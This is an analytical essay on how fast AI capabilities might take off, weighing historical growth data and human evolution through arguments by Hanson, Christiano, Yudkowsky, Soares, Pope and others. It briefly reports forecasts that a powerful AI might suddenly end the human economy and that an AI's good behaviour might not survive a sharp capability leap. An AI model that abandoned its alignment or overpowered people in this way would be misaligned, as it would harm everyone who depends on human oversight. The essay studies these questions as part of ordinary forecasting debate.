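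Holden Karnofsky used this agreement in *A note on historical economic growth* to argue that the prospect of explosive growth this century does not depend much on which model is right. He admitted there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern, and called Hanson's extrapolation a best guess if they do. But both forecasts rely on overlapping data and assume that acceleration will resume, so they are not independent evidence.

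### Two jumps and an average

Without animal brains, Hanson's series contains two jumps. Brian Holtz, commenting on a related model on LessWrong, suspected that people call them "phase shifts" to convince themselves that some law produces them. Ege Erdil replied that people can't simply assume present growth will continue forever either, and that any forecast of the next transition needs some model. That is true, but two jumps are too few to establish how much jumps vary. A third jump of 15-fold would not be very surprising, and it would make the economy double every year instead of every few weeks.

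In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson's method gives the same doubling time whether the next jump comes from a drug that makes people slightly more intelligent or from an AI that redesigns itself. He argued that the cause should affect the estimate. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, meaning that it covered all the ways a jump might happen.

Hanson's figure is a good answer for someone who has no idea what will cause the next jump. It is a weaker answer for someone who already expects the cause to be AI, or the drug, because that person wants an estimate for that particular cause and has evidence about it. For them, the figure is only a starting point to revise with whatever else they know.

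Hanson did not claim much certainty that past jumps in growth rates would predict the next one. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he described the end of the pattern as "only one or two bits of surprise", which means he gave it a chance of between a quarter and a half.

In the published debate, he also argued that the best evidence for long-lasting acceleration was human history, where most of the acceleration came from three sudden jumps in the growth rate. He therefore expected a takeoff to be another sudden jump rather than a smooth curve. He also expected it to be worldwide, because farming and industry had spread between societies, unless AI systems turned out to be as bad at sharing what they learn as humans and chimpanzees are with each other.

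How sudden the past jumps were depends on the measure. Hanson counted a jump as sudden if it took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. By that standard the industrial revolution was sudden, since it took a few centuries and the farming economy doubled every 900 years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* uses a stricter test, which requires the economy to double in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. That happened only before 3000 BC, the period with the worst data. By this test the industrial revolution was gradual, and people living through a similar transition would see growth pick up before it became extreme.

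### Growth since the 1960s, and AI's share

The 1960 model that predicted an infinite population by 2026 stopped fitting the data within a decade. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Economic growth has slowed less, partly because countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones, but catching up can't go on forever. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation.

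AI has not yet caused a jump in world economic growth. Output has grown by around 3 percent a year for most of the 2020s, compared with an average of 3.7 percent between 2000 and 2019. A growth mode that doubled output every two weeks, or even every four years, would be obvious, since the slower of these requires growth of 19 percent a year. Any visible effect of AI would be hard to interpret at first, because national accounts count data center construction as output, whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive.

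But the beginning of a new growth mode is hard to see in world output. Hanson pointed out that a new mode should exist on a small scale, growing at its own fast rate, long before it affects the total. His example was the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. The world economy took roughly a century to double around 1750 and didn't grow as fast as the journals until the twentieth century.

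Christiano gave a similar example for AI. Suppose the automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. When it makes up 1 percent of the total, it adds between 0.4 and 1 percentage point to annual growth, which is easy to confuse with an ordinary good year. Roughly four to eight years later, it would make up a tenth of the total and add about 5 points, and a year or two after that it would add 10. Ordinary growth today is therefore compatible with a very fast transition within a decade, if such a sector exists and keeps up its pace.

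The slow growth of recent decades counts most against Roodman's model, in which a larger economy should already be growing faster. It counts less against Hanson's idea of a sudden jump, though it undermines his figure of 6.3 years. It hardly bears on Yudkowsky's forecast, because he expects growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly becomes powerful enough to end the human economy. He doesn't expect the economy to double in four years before that, so economic statistics would not show it coming.

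## Why humans pulled so far ahead of other apes

Yudkowsky expects a sudden break partly because of how far humans pulled ahead of other apes. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the other great apes, and our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only about six million years ago, around 1 percent of the time animals have existed. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while humans build nuclear power plants. If such a modest change to a brain made so much difference, a modest change to an AI might do the same, and developers can triple the size of a model much faster than evolution can triple the size of a brain.

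This is also the only known case of one optimizer producing another that overtook it, so it is important to know whether the cause could recur.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano gave the best-known answer in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano starts from the idea that optimization steadily improves whatever it selects for, while other abilities can change in jumps. Natural selection favored survival and reproduction in chimpanzees, which had little to do with designing technology or building up knowledge. He therefore thinks that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at both, and that selection did not make those changes.

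Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection didn't at first favor the abilities that later let humans dominate the planet, even though dominance benefits the species. Selection can't favor a skill for its distant benefits, and it works mainly through individuals. A person who passes knowledge to the next generation barely benefits, even if the group benefits enormously. Once conditions changed and better learners had more children, selection for learning became strong. Progress from then on was continuous but looked like a leap.

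AI companies want useful systems and test for usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. If the ability to reason about anything is valuable, developers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it early. The ability would then appear first in systems much weaker than humans.

Christiano adds that the prior probability of this story limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose a leap like ours was certain if intelligence naturally comes in jumps. If it does not, suppose the leap still had probability q, because selection for culture might have started late. Seeing the leap then multiplies the odds that intelligence comes in jumps by 1/q. Someone who starts at 20 percent ends up at 33 percent if q is one half, and at 71 percent if q is one tenth. The chimpanzee comparison is therefore weaker evidence for jumps if it is more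 plausible that selection neglected something simple.

### Could developers miss something simple too?

Ngo split the argument into two questions. He gave a rough 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a rough 30 percent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Christiano's reply seems to depend on both being true, and the probability of that is only 15 percent if the two are independent. But Ngo considered the subject speculative and moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. He also pointed out that Christiano's "continuous" takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

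Chimpanzees have good memories and read each other's emotions fairly well, but they lack language, teaching and accurate imitation. Ngo considered three explanations:

- Cultural skills are not much use to a species until it is already clever and sociable (40 percent).
- They would be useful, but selection does not favor them directly (45 percent).
- They are too complex to evolve before other abilities are in place (15 percent).

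Christiano's argument depends on the second explanation. The first suggests that the value of culture itself rises abruptly, and Ngo supports it with work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy. If learners copy a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, it passes through ten learners on average before the first failure. At 95 percent it passes through twenty, and at 99 percent a hundred. A small gain in accuracy can therefore greatly increase how much a culture retains, regardless of what selection was favoring. But the calculation assumes that all skills are equally easy to copy. Building a house is harder to copy than catching a fish, so better copying might add skills one at a time, and culture would then grow more gradually.

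The second explanation also has some support, because a gift for language is useless without someone to talk to, and listeners have to worry about lies. Ngo was not fully convinced, because chimpanzees cooperate in other ways despite similar problems. He still gave this explanation the most weight, because he could imagine a few thousand years of selective breeding producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills.

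Even if selection did neglect something simple, developers could do the same. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limitations. Ngo doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee. An idea that people overlook for years may also cause a bigger jump when they find it, because computers will be more powerful by then. And developers can only train for what they can measure, so they may have to train a system on convenient tasks and hope that other abilities follow, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-3.

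Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that Ngo was asking how well an optimizer works, while Christiano's argument is about what it selects for. Shah imagined studying physics for years, then taking up abstract algebra because he needed it for relativity. He would learn it unusually fast, and a graph of his skill at algebra would show a leap. It would be strange to call his earlier ignorance an oversight, since he had been trying to learn physics. By the same reasoning, even developers as clumsy as natural selection should make their systems steadily more useful if they judge them by usefulness. Shah also asked whether a monkey with a mutation for slightly more culture would have more children. If not, natural selection would not have favored the mutation.

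Shah's distinction handles the example of neural networks better than the problem of measurement. A company that wants usefulness but trains for test scores resembles natural selection in the way that matters to Christiano, because it is selecting for something other than usefulness. Companies partly correct this mismatch when they find out whether customers will pay for a system. Ngo also noted that people can fill in for whatever abilities an AI lacks, which is help that an ape in the wild doesn't have.

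Ngo and Shah's remaining disagreement was about what would happen if someone bred monkeys for progress toward a technological civilization. Shah expected a much smoother rise than ours, while Ngo leaned slightly toward expecting another leap.

### Yudkowsky's answer

In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the same passage. Yudkowsky thought it made little difference why selection took so long to produce humans. Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals can also handle metallurgy and nuclear physics, which our ancestors never needed to understand. Selection changes a modest number of genes at a time, so he argued that a fairly small addition to an apelike brain must have opened up many subjects at once. In his words, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". Such designs exist whether or not selection favored those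 abilities, and AI developers could come across one too.

He complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and then found reasons to set aside the exceptions. He asked why, if a system with most of the technology should have a good part of the effect, no chimpanzees get a tenth of the way to the Moon. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* similarly argues that selection can only move a short distance at a time, so if ability rose very quickly, some of those short steps must have produced large jumps in ability. A reader replied that the rise may have been fast by evolutionary standards and still continuous, if selection for intelligence began late.

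Yudkowsky conceded that progress would look at least somewhat different when people select for generality, and he found it very plausible that general reasoning would first appear in AI systems simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he objected that we can infer little from this about what happens next. Developers might give such a system a hundred times more computing power soon afterwards, and it might already be able to write code, which no ape could do when it started to think.

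He is right that the human case is still evidence about possible minds even if selection started late. But his argument also requires that the change in the brain was small and that its effects were broad and quick, and biologists have evidence on each of these points.

### Toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from African and Indonesian sanctuaries with 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant took 16 kinds of test over several days. Tests of physical understanding included following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger and using a stick to reach something. Social tests included following someone's gaze and solving a puzzle after watching someone solve it. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children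 should have led by a similar margin in both areas.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with each other. Under their cultural intelligence hypothesis, children use those skills to absorb what their group knows, and this learning produces most of the other differences between adult humans and apes. If they are right, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

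The tie on physical tests is weaker evidence than it looks. A subject could succeed by guessing in 90 percent of the physical tasks but in only a third of the social ones, which makes differences in physical ability harder to detect. The children did better than both ape species at working out causes without touching anything, such as telling from the sound of a shaken cup where the food was. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the human specialty might be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the toddlers had most of their mental development ahead of them. The experiment shows that the human advantage in social learning appears first, but it can't show that culture produces all the other advantages of adult humans.

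The initial difference may be even simpler. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses Kliesch's proposal that it comes from the helplessness of human babies. A young chimpanzee can soon wander off and explore, but a human baby is mentally alert long before it can move around, so it spends months watching its caregivers. If this habit lasts into later childhood, slower physical development might explain much of the gap in social learning. That would be the kind of simple change Christiano has in mind.

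Social learning and general problem-solving may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) reports that zoo orangutans of the Sumatran species, which is more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean orangutans living in similar conditions. If more chances to learn from others favor better brains in general, culture could have made humans more general thinkers over time, without a separate lucky change.

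### An ordinary primate brain, only larger

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives estimates of about 8 billion cortical neurons for chimpanzees, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 5.6 billion for African elephants, whose brains are much larger than ours. So humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, but the ratio is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with human averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, which give ratios between 1.3 and 2.6 with the same chimpanzee figure.

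Apart from its size, the human brain is not very unusual. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* found that it has the mass and proportions expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. The extra size did not need a complicated redesign either. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, the brain is larger mainly because it keeps growing at its fetal rate into early infancy, after changes in how a few regulatory genes work.

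These findings support both Yudkowsky's claim that a small genetic change was enough and Christiano's claim that simple improvements were available. They count against the idea that humans needed an entirely new mechanism, at least in the brain's overall layout. Two brains with the same number of neurons could still be wired quite differently.

Brain size alone doesn't explain the difference either. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative that lived on the island of Flores between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 milliliters, close to a chimpanzee's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that it nonetheless made sophisticated tools. It may have inherited its techniques from ancestors with larger brains, but an ape-sized brain was evidently enough to keep the tradition going.

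### How cultural other animals are

It is harder to say now than it was twenty years ago that humans have cumulative culture and other animals do not. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* describes a more recent review of 50 years of research on Japanese macaques that wash sweet potatoes, which concluded that the monkeys have cumulative culture "at least in a simple form". Slania, Gómez-Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous*, report evidence that wild chimpanzees learn a broad range of behavior by watching others, not only striking skills such as tool use.

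Some researchers don't accept this picture. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes a long dispute between people who study captive apes, who have tended to doubt that ape culture resembles ours, and people who study wild apes, who have tended to think it does. Captive apes like those Herrmann and colleagues tested had to learn from a human stranger, which may be a poor guide to what they learn from their mothers. But Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made no significant difference whether apes dealt with a human or one of their own species.

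*Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* describes the main remaining differences between humans and chimpanzees as ones of mechanism and scale: humans imitate more exactly, and they try out, invent and spread new behavior more often and more quickly. If that is right, human culture began with more of something that other apes already had. A difference of degree in copying can still have a disproportionate effect.

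### Brains, tools and farming

The sequence of events is easier to establish than the causes. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews the African evidence for tools. The table combines its dates with brain volume estimates from *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* and other studies.

| Years ago | Typical brain volume | Tools and ways of life |
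|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | About 450 ml | Oldest known stone tools |
| 1.8 million | About 550 to 775 ml in early *Homo erectus* | First hand axes |
| 1.5 million | 900 to 1,150 ml in later *Homo erectus* | Bone tools, possibly fire |
| 800,000 | Rising | Barbed bone points, definite use of fire |
| 600,000 | Rising | Dependence on cumulative culture |
| 300,000 | About 1,350 ml in *Homo sapiens* | Flakes struck from carefully prepared stones |
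| 10,000 | Slightly falling | Farming |

Tool traditions are much older than the rapid accumulation of knowledge. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in the dates of sites with the oldest common type of African stone tool. They found none long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make the tools and later reinvented them. Toolmaking knowledge apparently passed from one generation to the next for over two million years before tools became complex enough to show that people relied on cumulative culture.

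That last date comes from a survey of stone tools by Paige and Perreault, and it could be too late, because wood, hide and knowledge of plants seldom survive. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a wider range of 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. Its best examples are tools such as stone-tipped spears, which are so hard to make that a learner probably needs teaching as well as watching. Accumulation seems to have begun before *Homo sapiens* existed.

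Biologists disagree about how steadily human brains grew. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that most of the growth happened gradually within species and was faster in more recent ones. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also supports acceleration. But *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* finds many long periods with little change, which would fit larger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones. Replacements would make growth more uneven, but it would still have been slow. If brains tripled between 3 million and 300,000 years ago, they doubled about every 1.7 million years. That is about twenty times as fast as Hanson's figure for the largest animal brains, but only about a thousandth of a percent per generation.

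The acceleration may have come from feedback. Key describes a loop in which tools and hunting gave early humans a richer diet, the extra energy supported a larger brain, and the larger brain allowed more complicated hunting and toolmaking. This fits Christiano's account well, because it explains how selection could go from barely favoring culture to strongly favoring it. It also qualifies Yudkowsky's claim that the human brain was a protected level, because what people made did change their brains by changing which brains survived, although far too slowly for anyone to notice.

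The loop had stopped enlarging brains by the time farming began. Our ancestors' brains reached an average of almost 1,500 ml late in the last ice age and have shrunk somewhat since, so farming, writing and science all arrived without an increase in brain size. Yudkowsky can reply, roughly as he told Christiano, that the brain was already general and people only had to add ideas. If so, the small change in the brain was not enough on its own, since people with brains like ours lived for almost 300,000 years before anyone farmed.

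### How sudden the step was

Christiano argued in 2021 that culture must have overtaken genetic evolution when the two were about equally fast, and he expected AI to overtake human researchers in the same way. If human researchers need about a year to double what AI can do, AI should take over that work when it also needs about a year, not when it needs ten seconds. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been "exactly as fast as evolutionary optimization".

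The archaeological record suggests, if only vaguely, that culture caught up with genetic evolution and then overtook it over something like a million years. Tools and brains have no common unit, but between about 1.8 million and 800,000 years ago, major new techniques appeared hundreds of thousands of years apart while brains grew noticeably, so neither culture nor genetic evolution seems clearly ahead in that period. By 10,000 years ago, culture could transform how people lived within a few hundred generations, during which genes changed rather little. This supports Christiano's view of the crossover itself, but does less to answer Yudkowsky, who is more concerned with how fast things went afterwards.

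The explanations also differ on when the important change happened and how sudden it was. If extra neurons made the difference, the change was gradual and took more than two million years. If more accurate copying did, the change may have been fairly abrupt, but its effects built up over hundreds of thousands of years. Yudkowsky's explanation allows the most sudden change in potential ability, since a brain either generalizes to new subjects or doesn't. Yet most of the achievements he points to came in the last 10,000 years.

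Yudkowsky called 10,000 years an eyeblink in evolutionary time, and suggested that AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or possibly an hour. Converting evolutionary time to AI time gives very different results depending on which change one counts. If the 70 years of AI research correspond to the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, then the time since farming began corresponds to about six weeks, the time since cumulative culture is first visible in stone tools to seven years, and two and a half million years of brain growth to nearly thirty. There is no particular reason to think that AI research and evolution progress at proportional rates, so even someone who knew which change mattered most could not infer a takeoff speed from when it happened.

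## Whether AI training repeats the step from genes to culture

People went from stone tools to spacecraft with much the same brains. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, expects AI to make a similar leap. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some team will eventually build an AI that works well far outside its training conditions and quickly masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He called this a "sharp left turn". He also predicted that the AI's good behavior would not survive the leap, but either prediction could be right without the other.

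Soares based the forecast largely on human evolution. Humans landed on the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering, and he expects that an AI will not need training for its most impressive feats either. When some people objected that rivals with slightly weaker AI would keep up, he answered that capabilities rose sharply in the only real example we have, since human machines far outdo all other animals' abilities in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

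He argues that humans outstripped the other animals because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that trains hard enough on almost any of them should eventually become good at thinking in general. He was not talking about recursive self-improvement, since humans pulled ahead without understanding their own minds well enough to redesign them. His claim covers all optimizers, and humans are his one example.

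Soares mentioned an objection he had often heard, that humans owe their power to culture and that nothing already in our culture can beat us. He chose not to argue the point. Pope's essay, which won first prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, develops this objection much further.

### What corresponds to what

The comparison has four levels: an outer search that finds designs for learners, an inner algorithm that does the learning, any knowledge that passes from one learner to others and accumulates, and what the learners can then do in the world. People disagree most about which level gradient descent belongs to.

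| Level | History of life | If gradient descent is like evolution | If gradient descent is like learning in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer search | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Researchers choosing architectures, settings and training methods |
| Inner algorithm | Learning in one brain | Learning inside the trained model, for example from what it reads in a conversation | Gradient descent |
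| Accumulation across learners | Culture | Records that models write for other models | Training data, including the output of older models |
| Effects | Human technology | A jump when learning inside the model overtakes gradient descent | No jump from this cause |

Yudkowsky treats gradient descent and natural selection as the same kind of outer loop. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar comparison, calling the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict internet text, "crappy evolution". He means that it gives the model a useful starting point, as evolution gives a zebra the ability to run within minutes of birth.

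In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the interviewer, Patel, objected that the human genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. Patel argued that evolution therefore supplies a method for learning more than it supplies knowledge, while training also fills a model with facts. Karpathy replied that a model memorizes facts during training but also picks up general procedures for solving problems, including ways to learn from the text it is given.

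Patel offered numbers that fit the third column of the table. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters can store about 0.07 bits per training token. While the model processes a conversation, it holds about 320 kilobytes per token of the conversation, or 35 million times as much. The gap looks a bit like the one between slow genetic change and fast learning. But the ratio does not measure how much faster the model learns in conversation, because holding information is not the same as learning from it.

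Pope and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, both prefer the last column. In Byrnes's version, the genome corresponds to the code a programmer writes to set up and train a model, and a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training itself. This seems the better match for most purposes, because gradient descent changes a model's parameters directly, much as experience changes the connections in a brain, while natural selection can't change those connections directly. But gradient descent also produces a system that can learn in a second way, so the third column has some merit.

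### Pope's argument

Pope's explanation of the human jump, and his reason for not expecting AI to repeat it, goes like this:

1. An animal's brain takes billions of small learning steps over its lifetime.
2. When the animal dies, almost everything it learned disappears. Selection passes on genes, which change only slightly in each generation.
3. Human culture saved part of what each generation learned, so the next could build on it.
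4. Because brains learn much faster than selection does, progress sped up enormously, without any sudden improvement in the brain.
5. AI developers do not train billions of learners and then throw away what they learned, so they have no comparable loss to stop.
6. The human jump is therefore no evidence that AI will jump.

Pope assumes that a brain takes two learning steps a second, or about 1.26 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step per generation. If culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still gains the equivalent of 126,000 steps per generation, which Pope rounds to 100,000 times the pace of genes. On these assumptions, culture advances faster than genes if it keeps more than one part in 1.26 billion.

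The calculation treats a learning step in a brain as worth at least as much as a generation of selection. That is generous to culture, since most of those steps go toward things every child has to learn again, such as walking and talking. Perreault found that artifacts changed only 1.5 to 6 times as fast as animal bodies, and hand axes hardly changed for about a million years. So 100,000 is at best how many times faster than genes culture could be under good conditions. But even if that figure is a thousand times too high, culture is still a hundred times as fast as genes, and the argument still holds.

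Pope argues that AI doesn't have the same problem as animals, even though companies usually train each leading model from scratch, because each model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used a ninth as much as the newest. If every model uses three times as much, the earlier ones used half as much. Even perfect reuse of all that past computing would therefore add only 11 to 50 percent, far less than a factor of 100,000.

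Developers also devote few resources to searching through designs. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and then trained one large model. Pope also describes experiments in which an outer process tunes an inner learner. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learner as on the outer process, while Pope estimates that the ratio in evolution was over a billion. Other researchers later got about the same results from that method after removing almost all the inner learning.

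Newer training methods are somewhat closer to evolution because a reasoning model can write a long chain of thought before a program scores its answer. If it writes 100,000 tokens per score, the ratio of inner steps to outer steps is 100,000 to one, which is still about 12,000 times smaller than Pope's figure for evolution. Training can also use the score to adjust the parameters that produced the reasoning, while natural selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes.

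Pope's argument is therefore strong for the learning in a model's parameters. AI companies are not wasting a huge amount of training that one simple trick could recover.

### Two routes to fast progress

Pope still thinks AI could take off quickly, in either of two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or an AI could look for new data that would teach it useful abilities. To get better at bioengineering, for example, it might run biological experiments and learn from the results much faster than human scientists can.

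He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because neither would suddenly release an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than any before it. He also expects narrower gains. In his view, humans became so versatile because science kept widening the range of things they could learn from, not because of a small change in the brain. An AI would likewise need data from each new field it entered.

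The first route has no real precedent in human evolution, because people have never been able to redesign their own brains. Pope concludes that forecasters should study AI development itself, as METR has since done at Anthropic.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) thought Pope had underestimated both routes. If an AI could do the work of a human researcher, and many copies could run at machine speed, he saw no reason research would not speed up by orders of magnitude. Automation might arrive one role at a time, but he expected the whole transition to take a few years at most, which seemed to him sharp enough to count as a sharp left turn. For comparison, farming societies lasted millennia, industrial ones centuries and the information age decades.

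He may be right about the speed, though Cotra estimates that ten times as much research labor only doubles the rate of progress. But his argument is that automating research would make progress fast, and its strength doesn't depend on how humans evolved. He introduced it by telling readers to ignore the parallel with evolution.

### Kulveit's doubts about culture

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected to the evolutionary half of Pope's account. Animals pass on a lot besides genes. Parents teach, young animals imitate, mothers influence their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in some regions of the cortex. If monkeys already had so much capacity for copying,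 and copying could make progress 100,000 times faster, it is odd that they did not use it more.

Kulveit suspects that something else was missing. In his account, culture was a second evolutionary process, in which people copied ideas from one another. Once ideas could spread faster than they died out, this process led to things that genetic evolution had not, such as fire, symbolic language and trade.

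To illustrate the difference, he imagined a spell that any ape can cast by repeating a certain string of 128 bits, and that raises the ape's fitness by 50 percent. Apes could always have copied 128 bits from one another, but none had found the right ones. When one ape finds them, fitness suddenly jumps, even though apes can pass on no more information than before. Language might have been a discovery of this kind. Apes can learn some signs from human teachers, and Kulveit thought that a wild group taught some signs might keep using them.

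If that is what happened, AI could make a similar jump, because a system that can exchange a lot of information may not yet have found the most useful thing to exchange. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025), an essay that tries to reconcile the two sides, repeats Kulveit's point that there is no agreement on whether the crucial innovation was language, accurate imitation or new social structures.

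Pope replied that the other ways animals pass on learning are already used to their limit. They give each generation a head start over one that had only genes, but that head start doesn't grow from one generation to the next, as it does in human culture. A chimpanzee that learns to fish for termites from its mother has an advantage over one that doesn't, but its own offspring will start no further ahead than it did.

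This is a good answer to the list of animal examples, but it doesn't explain why the head start began to grow. Early humans handed down toolmaking for over two million years before they clearly depended on cumulative culture, so passing on skills was evidently not enough. Pope later acknowledged that other conditions may also have been necessary, which is more plausible than his original claim that there was nothing else to explain. His main point still holds, since accumulated learning clearly drove the acceleration. But nobody knows what started the accumulation, so we can't be certain that AI has already been through the same step.

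Kulveit also questioned whether AI training has no comparable loss. If you teach GPT-4 something and then open a new conversation, what it learned is gone. In the table's third column, this is the equivalent of an animal's learning vanishing at death. When Patel put Pope's argument to Karpathy in October 2025, Karpathy similarly said that language models had no real equivalent of culture, such as a book that one model writes for others to read. The loss is less complete than at an animal's death, because companies can save conversations and train later models on them. Even so, Pope's claim is more plausible for what a model learns in training than for what it works out in use.

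### Mowshowitz and Pope on evidence

Pope concluded that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, then forecasters should not refer to evolution at all, even as an illustration. He compared evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who fit land mines in place of hubcaps. Their cars sometimes explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing about their own cars from this.

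Mowshowitz replied that this standard would rule out most forecasts from past cases, because the causes are never exactly the same. He argued that if civilization had instead developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, it would be crazy not to treat that as some evidence about AI. He concluded that the sudden rise that actually happened must be evidence as well.

The logic is sound unless the human rise was bound to be sudden, because an event supports a theory only if it would have been less likely had the theory been false. In his rejoinder, Pope said that Soares thinks the human jump would have been almost impossible unless optimizers have a general tendency to jump. Pope himself thinks the jump was almost certain either way, because culture stopped such an enormous waste, and he regarded Mowshowitz's slow civilization as nearly impossible. If Pope is right, the human jump is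 not evidence that optimizers in general tend to jump.

How much this matters depends on one's confidence in Pope's explanation. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance that optimizers have a general tendency to jump, and assumes that such a tendency would certainly have produced the human jump. If the forecaster is certain that Pope's explanation is right, the estimate stays at 20 percent. If the forecaster is only 80 percent sure, and thinks the jump had a 10 percent chance of happening without the tendency if the explanation is wrong, then the overall chance of the jump without the tendency is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the estimate rises to 23 percent. At 50 percent confidence, it rises to 31 percent.

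"No evidence" is therefore too strong, but the evidence is weak for anyone who finds Pope's explanation likely. The archaeological record gives some reason to doubt that explanation, because a long stretch of it looks much like Mowshowitz's imaginary history, with people passing on toolmaking while their tools improved extremely slowly.

Pope argued more convincingly that we should compare what a shared cause would do in each case, rather than how similar the cases are. More optimization brings more progress in both evolution and AI. In human evolution, culture made about a billion times as much optimization useful within a short time, so progress leapt. In AI, the same rule implies only that larger training runs will keep producing better models, so what human evolution teaches about optimization is not by itself a reason to forecast a leap.

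### Selection and accumulation

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for AI training. But he thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete, because progress depends on three things:

- *Generation*, which includes passing ideas on as well as having them.
- *Selection* of the ideas that work.
- *Open-ended accumulation*, in which new ideas build on the successful ones without any obvious limit.

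Pope deals mainly with generation. People exchange far more ideas than other animals do, and language models resemble people in this. Byrnes accepts that, but points out that generation without selection soon fills the record with nonsense, citing the misleading AI-made pictures that flood image searches.

People can select ideas by experiment or by judging whether they make sense. Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics despite receiving no new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved without outside data, but the rules of chess determined who had won each game. Software that checks formal proofs can provide similar feedback in mathematics, but law, military strategy and business have no equivalent check.

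Pope had described a general way for AI to learn by itself. If a system is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them, it can produce many, pick the best and train on those. Byrnes thinks this still understates what people do, because their judgment also improves with practice, even when they have nothing to check it against.

He therefore rejects Pope's suggestion that an AI's progress would depend on how fast it could gather new data. He argues that progress needs data, but that judgment drives and directs it. Some scientists learn far more than others from each measurement, and many useful results go unnoticed in published papers. Jaffe and Sherburn's results support him on this, since their best model saved computing time by choosing its experiments well.

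But the example of mathematicians may overstate how far judgment can go without testing. Byrnes raises this objection himself, in the voice of a cynic who says that philosophy, economics and other fields with few decisive tests have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He grants it only "a kernel of truth". Mathematics is an unusually favorable example, though, because a mathematician who doubts a proof can check it line by line. In most fields, even a system with excellent judgment would have to wait for some experiments to finish.

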